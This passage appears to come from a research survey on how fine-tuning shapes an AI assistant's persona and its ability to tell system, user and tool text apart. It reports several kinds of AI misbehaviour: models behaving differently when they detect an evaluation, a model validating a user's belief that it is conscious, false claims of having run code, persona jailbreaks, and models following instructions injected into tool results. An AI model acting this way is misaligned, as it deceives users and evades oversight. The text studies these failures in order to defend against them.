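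A simpler explanation is that inoculation prompting may work because the request leaves the model with less to learn. A chat model that follows instructions already gives insecure code a fairly high probability when the user asks for it, so the penalty on each token is small from the start and training changes the parameters less. This explanation doesn't involve a character, but it also doesn't explain why training on insecure code had such broad effects when users hadn't asked for it.

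Evidence from inside the model supports the idea that a character is involved. Wang and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that fine-tuning had made misaligned. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to accompany a recognisable concept. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", most strongly controlled the misalignment. Bad behaviour became more common when they strengthened this feature and less common when they weakened it. The feature was also active on pre-training documents that quoted morally questionable characters. These results support the explanation of why the behaviour spreads, but they do not show that an explicit request works by changing what the model infers about the Assistant.

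Some similar results involve no bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example saying that the United States had 38 states. A change in the kind of person who seems to be writing could produce that answer, but a general tendency towards harmful text could not.

In these experiments, the researchers fine-tuned models that could already act as assistants, so the results show how further examples can change an existing Assistant. They are less direct evidence about how SFT first creates one from a base model.

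### What statements and stories teach

The examples above all show the model how the Assistant replies. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues (2023) instead trained a language model on many paraphrases of the statement "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." None of the training examples showed Pangolin responding in German, but the model responded in German when the researchers told it to respond as Pangolin.

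The model had learned a fact about the assistant Pangolin as it might learn a fact about a city. The fact affected its behaviour only after the prompt identified the model as Pangolin, because the statements described Pangolin without telling the model that it was Pangolin. Identity training could make this link permanent. If a model has learned to identify itself as Beam, for instance, documents about how Beam behaves might affect how it acts without any reminder in the prompt. A model that mistakenly identifies itself as another company's product might likewise pick up habits from descriptions of that product.

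Hua and colleagues (2025) found a related effect using a real model's name. They trained Nvidia's Llama Nemotron on documents stating that Llama Nemotron adds type hints (notes on what kind of data each part of a program expects) to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added type hints when the prompt said it was being evaluated, or when it could infer this.

What people write about AI systems in general may also influence how later assistants behave, even when nobody intends it as training data. Marks and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that increasing the share of pre-training text about AI systems behaving badly made the finished assistants behave worse, and that increasing the share about AI systems behaving well made them behave better.

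*Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters, which are further removed from the Assistant than the training text above. The characters' traits could transfer to the Assistant when the Assistant resembled the characters. This result fits the idea that a model uses the same internal mechanisms for the Assistant as for people in stories. It fits less well with the Bayesian account above, because a story about somebody else is not direct evidence about the Assistant.

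### Human habits and inhuman mistakes

If the Assistant draws on characters from pre-training, it should sometimes behave like them in ways that no developer wanted. Marks and colleagues give several examples. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending machine business promised to deliver a customer's order in person and described its outfit as a navy blazer and a red tie.

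Human phrasing alone is weak evidence that the model represents a character, since a program trained on human text would probably write "our ancestors" either way. The invented blazer is harder to explain as a stock phrase, because it fits the role of a shopkeeper. Fictional AI also seems to have influenced the character. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and started its private reasoning with words about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", the goal of a dangerous AI in a well-known thought experiment. Anthropic's training is very unlikely to have rewarded this goal. But the researchers' words had already established that the Assistant had a secret goal, so the example shows where material for the character comes from, not what Claude normally aims for.

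Other behaviour looks nothing like a person's, and Marks and colleagues discuss it as complicating evidence. Models that can solve advanced maths problems have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, denied it at the start of its answer and then confirmed it again. Researchers have also used automatic search to find strings of apparent nonsense that make models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

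The researchers attribute these cases to the model simulating the Assistant badly. An author who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write characters who get it wrong, and an actor given contradictory stage directions will perform incoherently. They suggest that Haiku had learned two things about the Assistant that conflict in this case: that it is knowledgeable, and that it answers "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions, perhaps because these are often trick questions. On their view, a mistake counts against the persona selection model only if the text served some purpose other than portraying the character, such as carrying a hidden message.

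These explanations are plausible, but they make the account hard to test on behaviour alone, because human-like behaviour counts as evidence for it and most inhuman behaviour can be attributed to the model portraying the Assistant imperfectly. Measurements of what happens inside the model are more useful, because they could have shown that the Assistant has nothing in common with other characters.

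### A direction for the Assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, made such measurements in three chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote system prompts for 275 roles, including an editor, a jester, a ghost and a hive. Each model answered 240 questions under five prompts per role, for a total of 1,200 responses per role. The researchers used a judge model to remove responses in which the model had not taken on the role, then averaged the model's activations over the rest to get a vector, or list of numbers, for each role. They did the same for the model's default behaviour, using prompts such as "Respond as yourself" or no system prompt.

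The researchers first looked for the directions in which the role vectors differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as a bard, a ghost or a bohemian at one end to an evaluator, a reviewer or an analyst at the other. The default Assistant was only 0.03 from the analysts' end, on a scale from 0 to 1 between the most extreme roles. On the next nine directions, it was around the middle.

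They then defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the difference between the default average and the average of the roles:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar{h}_r$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}}$ is the average activation for default responses, $\bar{h}_r$ is the average for role $r$, and $R$ is the number of roles that the model fully played. The projection of a response's activations onto $v$ measures how close the model is to its default character.

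Lu and colleagues tested whether this direction affects behaviour by adding it to or subtracting it from the model's activations as the model wrote. They chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as a lawyer or a debugger, which the models normally played while still identifying themselves as AI. When the researchers told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. After they moved its activations away from the Assistant, it still wrote as a helpful professional but introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Qwen tended to invent human identities, Gemma tended to invent nonhuman ones, and Llama invented both equally often. When the researchers moved the activations further, Llama and Gemma both began to write in a mystical, theatrical style.

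Steering in the other direction, towards the Assistant, made the models harder to misuse. The researchers used 1,100 prompts that gave a model a harmful persona and then asked it a harmful question. Without steering, the models gave harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Steering significantly lowered the rate, usually because the models gave harmless answers rather than refusals.

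Two experiments suggest that the axis partly existed before post-training. When the Gemma base model processed the chat version's responses, its main directions were nearly identical to the chat model's. The researchers also used the chat models' axis to steer two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer about people with a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI.

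Both experiments used something from the chat model, either its responses or its axis. They show that the base models could already represent the difference, but not that the base models had a distinct Assistant character. Chatbot transcripts in the pre-training data may also have contributed to the similarity.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed the directions for individual traits through training. Directions extracted early in pre-training still controlled the same traits after all of post-training, so post-training had not replaced them. It did weaken some traits, mostly during direct preference optimization, a form of preference training that comes after SFT. Some of what people notice about an assistant's character may therefore come from preference training rather than from imitating transcripts. The three chat models that Lu and colleagues studied had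 also been through more than SFT.

### Conversations that move a model away

Users can also move a model along the axis by talking to it. Lu and colleagues had three other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. The target models, which had no system prompt, stayed close to the Assistant when the subject was coding or writing, but moved steadily away in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of whether AI is conscious. The researchers call this movement away persona drift. The table shows the kinds of messages associated with each outcome.

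| Kept the model near the Assistant | Moved it away |
|---|---|
| Requests for a clearly limited task | Pressure to reflect on its own workings |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe what it experiences |
| Requests to edit or refine text | Requests to write in a particular voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Disclosures of emotional distress |

The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous response. The model's position therefore seems to depend more on the latest message than on a gradual loss of its character. Drift can still build up over a conversation because each message usually continues the subject of the one before it.

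Distance from the Assistant does not always make a model harmful. Prompting Qwen to play an angel or a demon moved it about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon was more likely to answer harmful questions afterwards. Across all roles, distance and harmful answers were moderately correlated (0.39 to 0.52). Some conversations were still serious. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen hedged at first but later assured the user that they were "touching the edges of something real".

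To prevent this, the researchers set a minimum $\tau$ for the projection on the axis and corrected the activations $h$ only when they fell below it:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

If the projection $\langle h, v\rangle$ is above $\tau$, the second term is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise the formula adds just enough of $v$ to bring the projection up to $\tau$. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful responses to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of general ability. In a replay of the conversation about consciousness, Qwen no longer encouraged the user's beliefs.

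The finding that coding keeps models in character may not hold for long sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organizations after long sessions of software work with tools. Some drifted substantially, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves, while others hardly changed. Replacing the earlier part of the session with a summary did not reliably undo the drift. The two results are compatible because *ContextEcho* measured drift with a judge's scores rather than activations, and its sessions were much longer than 15 turns.

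### What might be behind the character

Marks and colleagues are confident that the Assistant explains much of how AI assistants behave, but not that it explains all of it. They describe a range of views about what else might be involved.

At one extreme, the language model has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. People often picture this as a shoggoth, a tentacled creature from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. Knowing the Assistant's character would then not be enough to predict the system's behaviour, because the model could stop playing the Assistant when it had a reason to.

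At the other extreme, the model is a neutral simulator, which Marks and colleagues compare to an operating system. It has no preferences about what the Assistant does. Any goals in its output belong to the characters it simulates, so making the Assistant safe would make the system safe.

Between these extremes, post-training might create a simple mechanism that chooses between characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob wouldn't be lying, since he doesn't know what happened, but the system as a whole would still mislead the user.

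The writer nostalgebraist raises a different objection in the 2025 essay *the void*, arguing that developers never specified the character properly. As *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises the argument, post-training introduces the assistant as an underspecified fictional character, and the model fills the gaps with patterns from pre-training and from inconsistent examples of assistant behaviour. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* raises the related worry that the Assistant could combine many speakers' traits and have values that nobody intended.

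This objection is largely compatible with the persona selection model, and Marks and colleagues list nostalgebraist among the writers who developed the idea before them. The two views differ mainly in emphasis. If the training data leave most of the character open, the question of what the Assistant would do in an unfamiliar situation may have no definite answer.

There are two main reasons to expect characters to explain most of an assistant's behaviour. First, pre-training has already taught the model to simulate people with goals, so adapting one of these characters is an easier way to fit the post-training data than learning to pursue goals from scratch. Second, post-training mostly rewards things that a knowledgeable, helpful person might write. Both reasons could weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning, especially on tasks unlike anything in human writing. Marks and colleagues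 had not noticed the account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but that was an informal impression.

### Telling the views apart

Text outside the assistant's turns is a good place to look for a hidden agent, because such an agent would still be present when the Assistant was not speaking. Marks and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.6 with "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting. The model continued the text as if it were part of a data file for a programming notebook, rather than writing a poem. A base model might well do the same, so the output showed no sign of an agent pursuing its own aims.

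In another experiment, by contrast, the model favoured the outcome Claude would prefer when continuing a user's message. The researchers wrote a message in which the user promised the model one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a probability problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. They stopped the message just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pattern was consistent across 50 versions with different tasks, including ones that swapped heads and tails. The base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

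A pure simulator should give both sides of a fair coin roughly equal probability, so this result counts against the strictest version of the simulator view. It doesn't establish that there is a hidden agent, because the Assistant's preferences may have leaked into the rest of the model's writing, or the model may have learned to write stories that go well for the Assistant. Repeating the test with a coin flip that affects only two strangers in a novel could help narrow this down. If the preferences have leaked, the model should still favour pleasant tasks, whereas an agent protecting its own interests would have no reason to favour either side.

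In the example of Alice and Bob, the model's answers would be the same whether it was simulating a lying character or had switched to a different persona, so telling the two apart requires examining its activations. If the facts about the Olympics were active while the model generated a denial of knowing them, that would suggest a lying character. Switching would be suggested if the facts were absent and the activations had moved towards a different persona. In that case, a test for lying could miss the deception.

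How much an assistant varies when developers leave its character open is evidence relevant to nostalgebraist's objection. The objection fits the strong influence of the latest message on a model's position along the Assistant Axis, and the influence of what people write about AI. If the objection is right, describing the character more fully in the training data should make the assistant more consistent in unfamiliar conversations. There would be less reason to expect this if a hidden agent were playing the assistant, because better descriptions might improve only the performance.

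Claude Sonnet 4.5 had much more training than SFT alone, so the coin experiment can't show which stage gave it this preference. Running the same test on a base model, on the checkpoint immediately after SFT and on the finished model would show whether imitating the Assistant's replies is enough to affect what the model writes for anyone other than the Assistant.

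## How the model tells whose text it is reading

To respond well, a chat model has to distinguish between the system message, the user's questions, tool results and its own earlier replies. "Translate this into French" is an instruction if the user wrote it, but part of the text to summarise if it appears on a web page that the user wants summarised. The chat template labels every message, but the loss rewards correct predictions of the assistant's tokens whether or not the model uses the labels.

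### Cues that agree in training

In ordinary transcripts, the role label is only one of several signs of who wrote a message. System messages come first and usually set a task. User messages come later and often ask questions. The model's private reasoning has a clipped style. Because these signs nearly always agree, a model can fit the training data by relying on any of them.

*The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from its training data in which the system message asks the model to predict whether the answer to a question will be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. The user writes "What if humans could live forever?", and the correct reply is "Hypothetical". A model could get this right by following the text under the system label, the text that sets a classification task, or the text at the start of the conversation. All three rules give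 the same reply and therefore the same loss, but they give different results if the conversation changes.

| Rule the model has learned | Original conversation | Contents of the two messages swapped | General remarks added before the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the system label | "Hypothetical" | Discusses living forever | "Hypothetical" |
| Follow the classification task | "Hypothetical" | "Hypothetical" | "Hypothetical" |
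| Follow the start of the text | "Hypothetical" | Discusses living forever | May discuss living forever |

Pre-training probably inclines a model to identify speakers by style. Most documents do not label the speaker of every passage, so a base model has to infer the speaker from the wording. Fine-tuning then adds labels that mostly match what the wording already suggests, so it puts little pressure on the model to stop relying on style.

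### Two shortcuts

Wang and colleagues tested which cues a model learns from SFT, using about 2,300 training examples with 50 different system instructions. GPT-4 wrote user messages that could each be read as either material for the task or a separate request, and the target replies always treated them as material. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct and checked their findings on Gemma 2 9B. Both were already chat models, so the results show what further SFT teaches rather than how a base model first learns about roles.

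The researchers used only harmless training examples, because a model trained on hostile messages could pass a test by recognising their wording. They then tested the models on user messages written to defeat the system instruction. The original Llama model responded correctly at most 10% of the time on any of the four test sets, while the fine-tuned version scored between 33% and 90%.

The fine-tuned model seemed to tell the roles apart, but it may have been going by the type of task. In one failure, it carried out a user's request for a grammar check although the system message set a different task. Grammar checking resembled the tasks in the system messages it had been trained on. To test this explanation, the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples. The output stayed largely the same, whereas a model that relied on the role labels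 would have responded differently.

Wang and colleagues then added swapped examples to the training data, with target replies that ignored the user's message even when it contained a familiar task. This raised the scores to between 72% and 96%, but the new model had a second shortcut.

Every system message in the training data contained only the task, so the task always came at the start. Real system messages often begin with general remarks such as "You are an AI assistant." When the researchers put remarks like this before the task, the model became much more likely to follow the user instead. The same remarks had less effect when they came after the task. In a test where the correct answer was "Yes" or "No", the first few added sentences reduced accuracy from 100% to below 50%.

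The meaning of the added sentences could have caused this, so the researchers also tested distance alone. In one test, they inserted empty filler such as line breaks. In another, they changed only the position numbers, which mark each token's place in the sequence. In both tests, as the task's distance from the start increased, the model gradually stopped treating it as an instruction. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model gave priority to the first tokens and treated everything after them alike, whether it came from the system message or the user.

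More varied training data reduced this shortcut too, but developers have to find a shortcut before they can correct it this way. Wang and colleagues suspect that pre-trained models are already very good at marking the first tokens of a text, but less good at recognising the markers between roles, which are rare in pre-training.

### The same sentence in two roles

Training a model to resist conflicting instructions can make it more cautious without making it better at telling roles apart. Wang and colleagues showed this in a separate experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on an OpenAI method for teaching models to prioritise system messages over user messages. They tested it with system messages that told it to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice. They added a sentence cancelling the restriction either in the user's message, where the model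 should ignore it, or at the end of the system message, where the model should follow it.

| How often the model refused | Cancelled in the user's message | Cancelled in the system message |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 100% | 74% |
| After fine-tuning | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 refused less often when the system message cancelled its own restriction than when the user's message tried to cancel it, so the role made some difference. After fine-tuning, the role made almost no difference. The model had apparently learned to refuse whenever it saw this kind of wording, which would fit training data in which only users wrote it. A test with the sentence only in the user's message would have shown nearly perfect behaviour both before and after fine-tuning.

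The experiment was small, with 50 examples and 10 responses per prompt. A system message is also confusing when it first forbids something and then allows it, so even a model that reads roles perfectly might sometimes refuse. That confusion does not explain why the difference disappeared, because the messages were equally confusing before fine-tuning.

### A gap in the position numbers

Instead of correcting one shortcut after another, Wang and colleagues tried to make a reliable difference between the roles easier to detect. If the last token of the system message has position number $k$, the first token after it normally has $k+1$. Their method, position-enhanced fine-tuning, gives it the number

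$$k + 1 + d$$

where $d$ is a fixed gap. With a gap of 512, for example, a system message that ends at position 8 is followed by a user message that starts at 521 instead of 9. The numbers then continue from there, so the order within each message stays the same. A header only marks the beginning of a message, whereas the gap changes the position of every token in the user's message.

The best gap was 512 for Llama and 256 for Gemma. Training on the original data, without swapped examples, gave uneven improvements. On the two hardest test sets, Llama's scores rose from 33% to 62% and from 33% to 37%, and Gemma's rose from 70% to 92% and from 37% to 50%. On one of the easier sets, Llama's score fell from 90% to 85%. Llama's accuracy on ordinary inputs was only slightly lower with a gap of 512 (96%) than with standard SFT (98%). Training the embeddings of the header tokens never changed a score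 by more than five percentage points.

The gap is still a cue based on position, but it is more dependable than closeness to the start because the software sets it according to the role, however long the system message is. The experiments used only one system message followed by one user message, so they do not show how well the method would work in a long conversation with many changes of speaker.

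### Measuring roles inside the model

A model that follows the wrong instruction may have misread the role of the text, or may have read the role correctly and ignored it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) developed role probes to distinguish these cases in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. The probes are simple classifiers that use a model's activations to estimate which role it assigns to a token.

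For each model they studied, they took 250 passages of ordinary pre-training text and put every passage inside the markers for each of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The text was identical across roles, so the probe could learn only how the markers changed the activations. If $h_t$ is the activation for token $t$, the probe estimates the probability of role $r$ as

$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h_t + b_r)}{\sum_{s} \exp(w_s \cdot h_t + b_s)}$$

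The probe learns the weights $w_r$ and the constant $b_r$ for each role. The sum covers all the roles, so the estimates add up to one.

The researchers then used the probe on a real conversation between a user and gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. They tested the conversation with the correct markers, without any markers, and with everything inside a single user message. The table gives the average probability the probe assigned to each piece of text's original role.

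| Original role of the text | Correct markers | No markers | All inside user markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

Removing the markers or using the wrong ones hardly affected the estimates. When the model's reasoning was inside the user message, the probe gave it only a 2% probability of being user text.

In a larger test, the researchers put each of 200 conversations entirely inside tool markers and tested four models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The probe still gave the users' messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, compared with 84% to nearly 100% under the correct markers. The probability that they were tool text rose to only 9% to 20%. The assistant's replies were affected even less, with an 85% to 98% probability of being assistant text. The markers therefore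 had some effect on the probe's results, but much less than style did.

Distance from the markers is unlikely to be the main reason. The probes were trained on 1,024-token passages with markers only at the ends, and they still identified the role of new passages accurately. So in neutral text, the markers have a lasting effect on the activations.

Ye and colleagues call this failure role confusion. Its main security consequence is that a model may give untrusted text the authority of a role because the text resembles text from that role.

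Position seems to matter for system messages as style does for other roles. The researchers removed the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system message, with its correct markers, at token 100. The probe gave the unmarked text at the start a nearly 100% probability of being system text. That probability then fell steadily, and the real system message scored only about 5%, much like the text just before it. This resembles the second shortcut that Wang and colleagues found in a model with different training. The standard message normally opens every gpt-oss conversation, so the model may never have needed to recognise it anywhere else.

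### What the probes can show

A probe can be very accurate without measuring what it seems to measure. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to recognise three types of reasoning in Qwen3-14B, and it reached 100% accuracy. But each type came from a different dataset. After the researchers removed information about the dataset, number of answer options and response length from the activations, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance for three types.

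Ye and colleagues avoided this problem in training their probes by using the same text for every role. It could return when the probes are used on real dialogue, where the roles differ in style as well as in their markers.

Ye and colleagues interpret their results as showing that markers and style activate the same internal representation of a role, though they acknowledge in a footnote that "the same feature" more precisely means overlapping linear projections. Another possibility is that reasoning markers lead the model to predict text in a certain style, and the probe may have learned to detect that prediction. Text in that style could then score high whatever its markers are, while the model might still represent the true label in a way the probe doesn't measure. The model can also use attention to draw on the header directly.

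The probe's estimates are somewhat related to the model's behaviour. Ye and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b 160 prompts in which the system message and the user's message conflicted, and measured its activations before it replied. They used the ratio of the system and user estimates to predict which instruction the model would follow. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these predictions scored 0.74, while predictions based on the number of tokens scored 0.59.

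Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the method to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Some of their prompts contained outside text with instructions the models should not have followed. They measured on the same scale how well the system-role estimate separated these prompts from harmless ones.

| Measure | Model | Cases where the model followed the instruction | Cases where it did not |
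|---|---|---|---|
| System-role estimate | Qwen3.6 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| System-role estimate | Gemma 4 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attention to the original task | Qwen3.6 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the original task | Gemma 4 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

The role estimate was more closely related to cases where the model followed the instruction, but a measure of attention was even more closely related. Both the model's reading of roles and the text it draws on when writing its reply may therefore help explain its behaviour. Gupta and Tembey describe their version of the role probe as exploratory, so their results are not a strict test of the original.

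These results don't show that SFT caused the models to rely on style. The four models in the larger test have roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, and all had training beyond SFT. They could have started relying on style in pre-training, and later training could have left that mostly unchanged. To find out, researchers could run the probes on the same model at each stage of training. They could also vary the training data so that style and position no longer predict the role.

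### The instruction hierarchy

Telling roles apart matters most when their instructions conflict. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy and a way to train models to follow it. System messages outranked user messages, which outranked tool results. OpenAI now places developer messages between system and user messages.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule by starting with all possible replies and going through the roles from the highest to the lowest. If $\mathcal{B}_{i-1}$ is the set of replies still allowed, and $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the set that satisfies the next role's instructions, then

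$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if at least one reply is in both sets} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the system message requires English, the developer asks for at most 50 words, and the user asks for French. The first two instructions are compatible, but the third conflicts with the system message, which takes priority. The model should therefore reply in English, in at most 50 words. To work this out, it has to know which role each instruction came from.

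Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the hierarchy with reinforcement learning, and its average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. To keep the model from learning to refuse anything that looked suspicious, they included harmless requests rewritten to look forbidden and counted a refusal as a failure. Its score on these tasks rose from 79% to 100%. Users seem to like the trained model's ordinary responses slightly less, since a score meant to reflect their preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

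In this training data, only the lower-priority messages contained the conflicting instructions that an attacking model had written. Wang and colleagues had criticised this arrangement because a model can learn to recognise the wording instead of the role. The results do not rule this out. Scores rose from 84% to 95% for conflicts between system and user messages and from 83% to 95% for developer and user messages, but stayed at 86% for system and developer messages. The model may have learned to be more careful with user messages without getting better at comparing roles in general, although the system–developer test may also have been harder to improve on.

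Current models vary widely in how well they follow the hierarchy. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. On average, the models followed the system message over the user 84.6% of the time, and the user's task over instructions in tool results 69.6% of the time. The table shows results for some of the models.

| Model | System above user | User above tool |
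|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

When there was no conflict, the models succeeded at similar tasks 96.6% of the time for system instructions and 98.3% for tool use, so a lack of ability did not cause most of the failures.

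The kind of instruction in the tool result also mattered. When tool results told models to break a rule, the models kept to restrictions on disclosing information 80.3% of the time on average, but kept the format of their answer only 49.8% of the time. A model that went purely by role would ignore both kinds of instruction equally well, so the difference suggests that models partly go by how harmful an instruction looks. They might also recognise that the formatting instruction came from a tool and follow it anyway because it seems harmless.

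### Marking the role of every token

Some researchers have proposed building the role into the model's input. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu and colleagues, 2025), as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes it, adds a learned embedding for the role to every token. If $E(x_t)$ is the usual embedding of token $x_t$, and $S(r_t)$ is the embedding for its role, the model receives

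$$e_t = E(x_t) + S(r_t)$$

The same word therefore has a different input representation in a system message, a user message and outside data. The software knows each message's role and can add the matching embedding, so whoever wrote the text can't change the embedding by imitating another role. Unlike closeness to the start, this signal doesn't weaken as the conversation gets longer.

Wang and colleagues call the method's results on standard tests strong, but note that it still needs testing in experiments like theirs, which separate role recognition from other cues. Even with an accurate label on every token, the model may give the new embedding little weight if the training data still allow it to identify roles by style or position. Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to check whether such a method changes how the model represents roles or only teaches it to recognise more patterns.

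Another option is to change the training examples. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) swaps the system and user roles in an example to create a second one. The wording is the same in both, so only the roles show which instruction has priority. Wang and colleagues had similarly used swapped messages to correct their first shortcut. Role embeddings and swapped examples could work together, since the embeddings make the role easier to detect and the swapped examples train the model to use it.

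### Recognising a role without acting on it

A model that identifies every role correctly may still follow the wrong instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) uses models' written reasoning to sort their failures into three types. The model may overlook or misstate the relevant instruction, notice it but misjudge which instruction has priority, or decide correctly and then write a reply that contradicts that decision.

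Researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with up to eight harmless exchanges between the system instruction and the conflicting user message. The models generally failed more often in longer conversations. In tasks about rules such as word counts, Qwen3.6 mostly chose the wrong priority when the conflicting messages were close together, but increasingly overlooked the system instruction as the distance grew. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on safety tasks, it had usually reached the correct decision in its reasoning but not followed it. These categories of failure are approximate because written reasoning is not a complete record of what happens inside a model.

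A simpler experiment avoids some of this uncertainty. The system message told Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English, and the last user message asked for a response in French. With one exchange between the two instructions, Gemma replied in English 61.7% of the time, and with eight exchanges it never did. When the researchers asked it directly whether the instructions conflicted, it answered almost perfectly at every conversation length, but it did not take the conflict into account when writing an ordinary reply.

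Other studies have also found that models can recognise a risk without acting on it. In *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026), a model that processes images and text sometimes pointed out a possible conflict with the system message in its reasoning, then gave an unsafe answer. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues (2026), who examined 634 steps in which a probe detected that Qwen3-8B had encountered an unauthorised instruction. In 47% of these steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did nothing to protect against it.

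Some models mainly need an explanation of what a role means. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, Grok 4.20 resisted instructions in tool results 31.0% of the time with no warning, and 88.9% of the time when the system message explained in detail that tool results were untrusted. The model must already have been able to tell these instructions apart from the user's, at least roughly, for the explanation to help so much. The same explanation made no difference to Qwen 3 235B-A22B, which stayed at about 5%.

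Better role markers can help a model that cannot tell who wrote an instruction. They would help Gemma less in the French example, because it could already identify the conflict. A model like that needs training examples in which the correct reply depends on an instruction from much earlier in the conversation.

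## What imitating transcripts guarantees about behaviour in new conversations

Mathematical results predict how a model will behave in new conversations that resemble its training data, if it was trained on a large set of transcripts until the loss was as low as possible. But in practice, users explain what they want in pieces, software changes the chat template, and other developers fine-tune the model again. Experiments are a better guide to how the model behaves in these cases.

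### What a low loss secures

Over many transcripts, the loss is lowest when the model gives each reply the probability it has in the data. Suppose that in 70% of the transcripts that open with a certain request, the assistant answers at once, and in the other 30% it first asks for a missing detail. The model with the lowest loss answers at once 70% of the time. It learns the whole range of replies, including their faults, rather than just the best one. If one reply in twenty gives a wrong date, about one in twenty of the model's replies will too.

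Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give an exact version of this, which Foster and colleagues proved in 2024. Let $\pi^*$ be the source of the transcripts, $\hat\pi$ the trained model, $n$ the number of transcripts, and $\Pi$ the set of models that training can choose from. If $\Pi$ includes a model that behaves exactly like the source, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

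$$D_H^2(\hat\pi, \pi^*) \leq \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, which is zero when the model and the source give the same replies with the same probabilities. Now let $r$ be any score for a reply between 0 and 1, such as its accuracy or politeness. The average scores satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] \geq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - D_H(\hat\pi, \pi^*)$$

If the transcripts have an average score of 0.9 and the distance between the model and the transcripts is 0.1, the model's average score is at least 0.8. Halving the distance takes four times as many transcripts. The result holds for every way of scoring, so the developer doesn't have to choose one before training.

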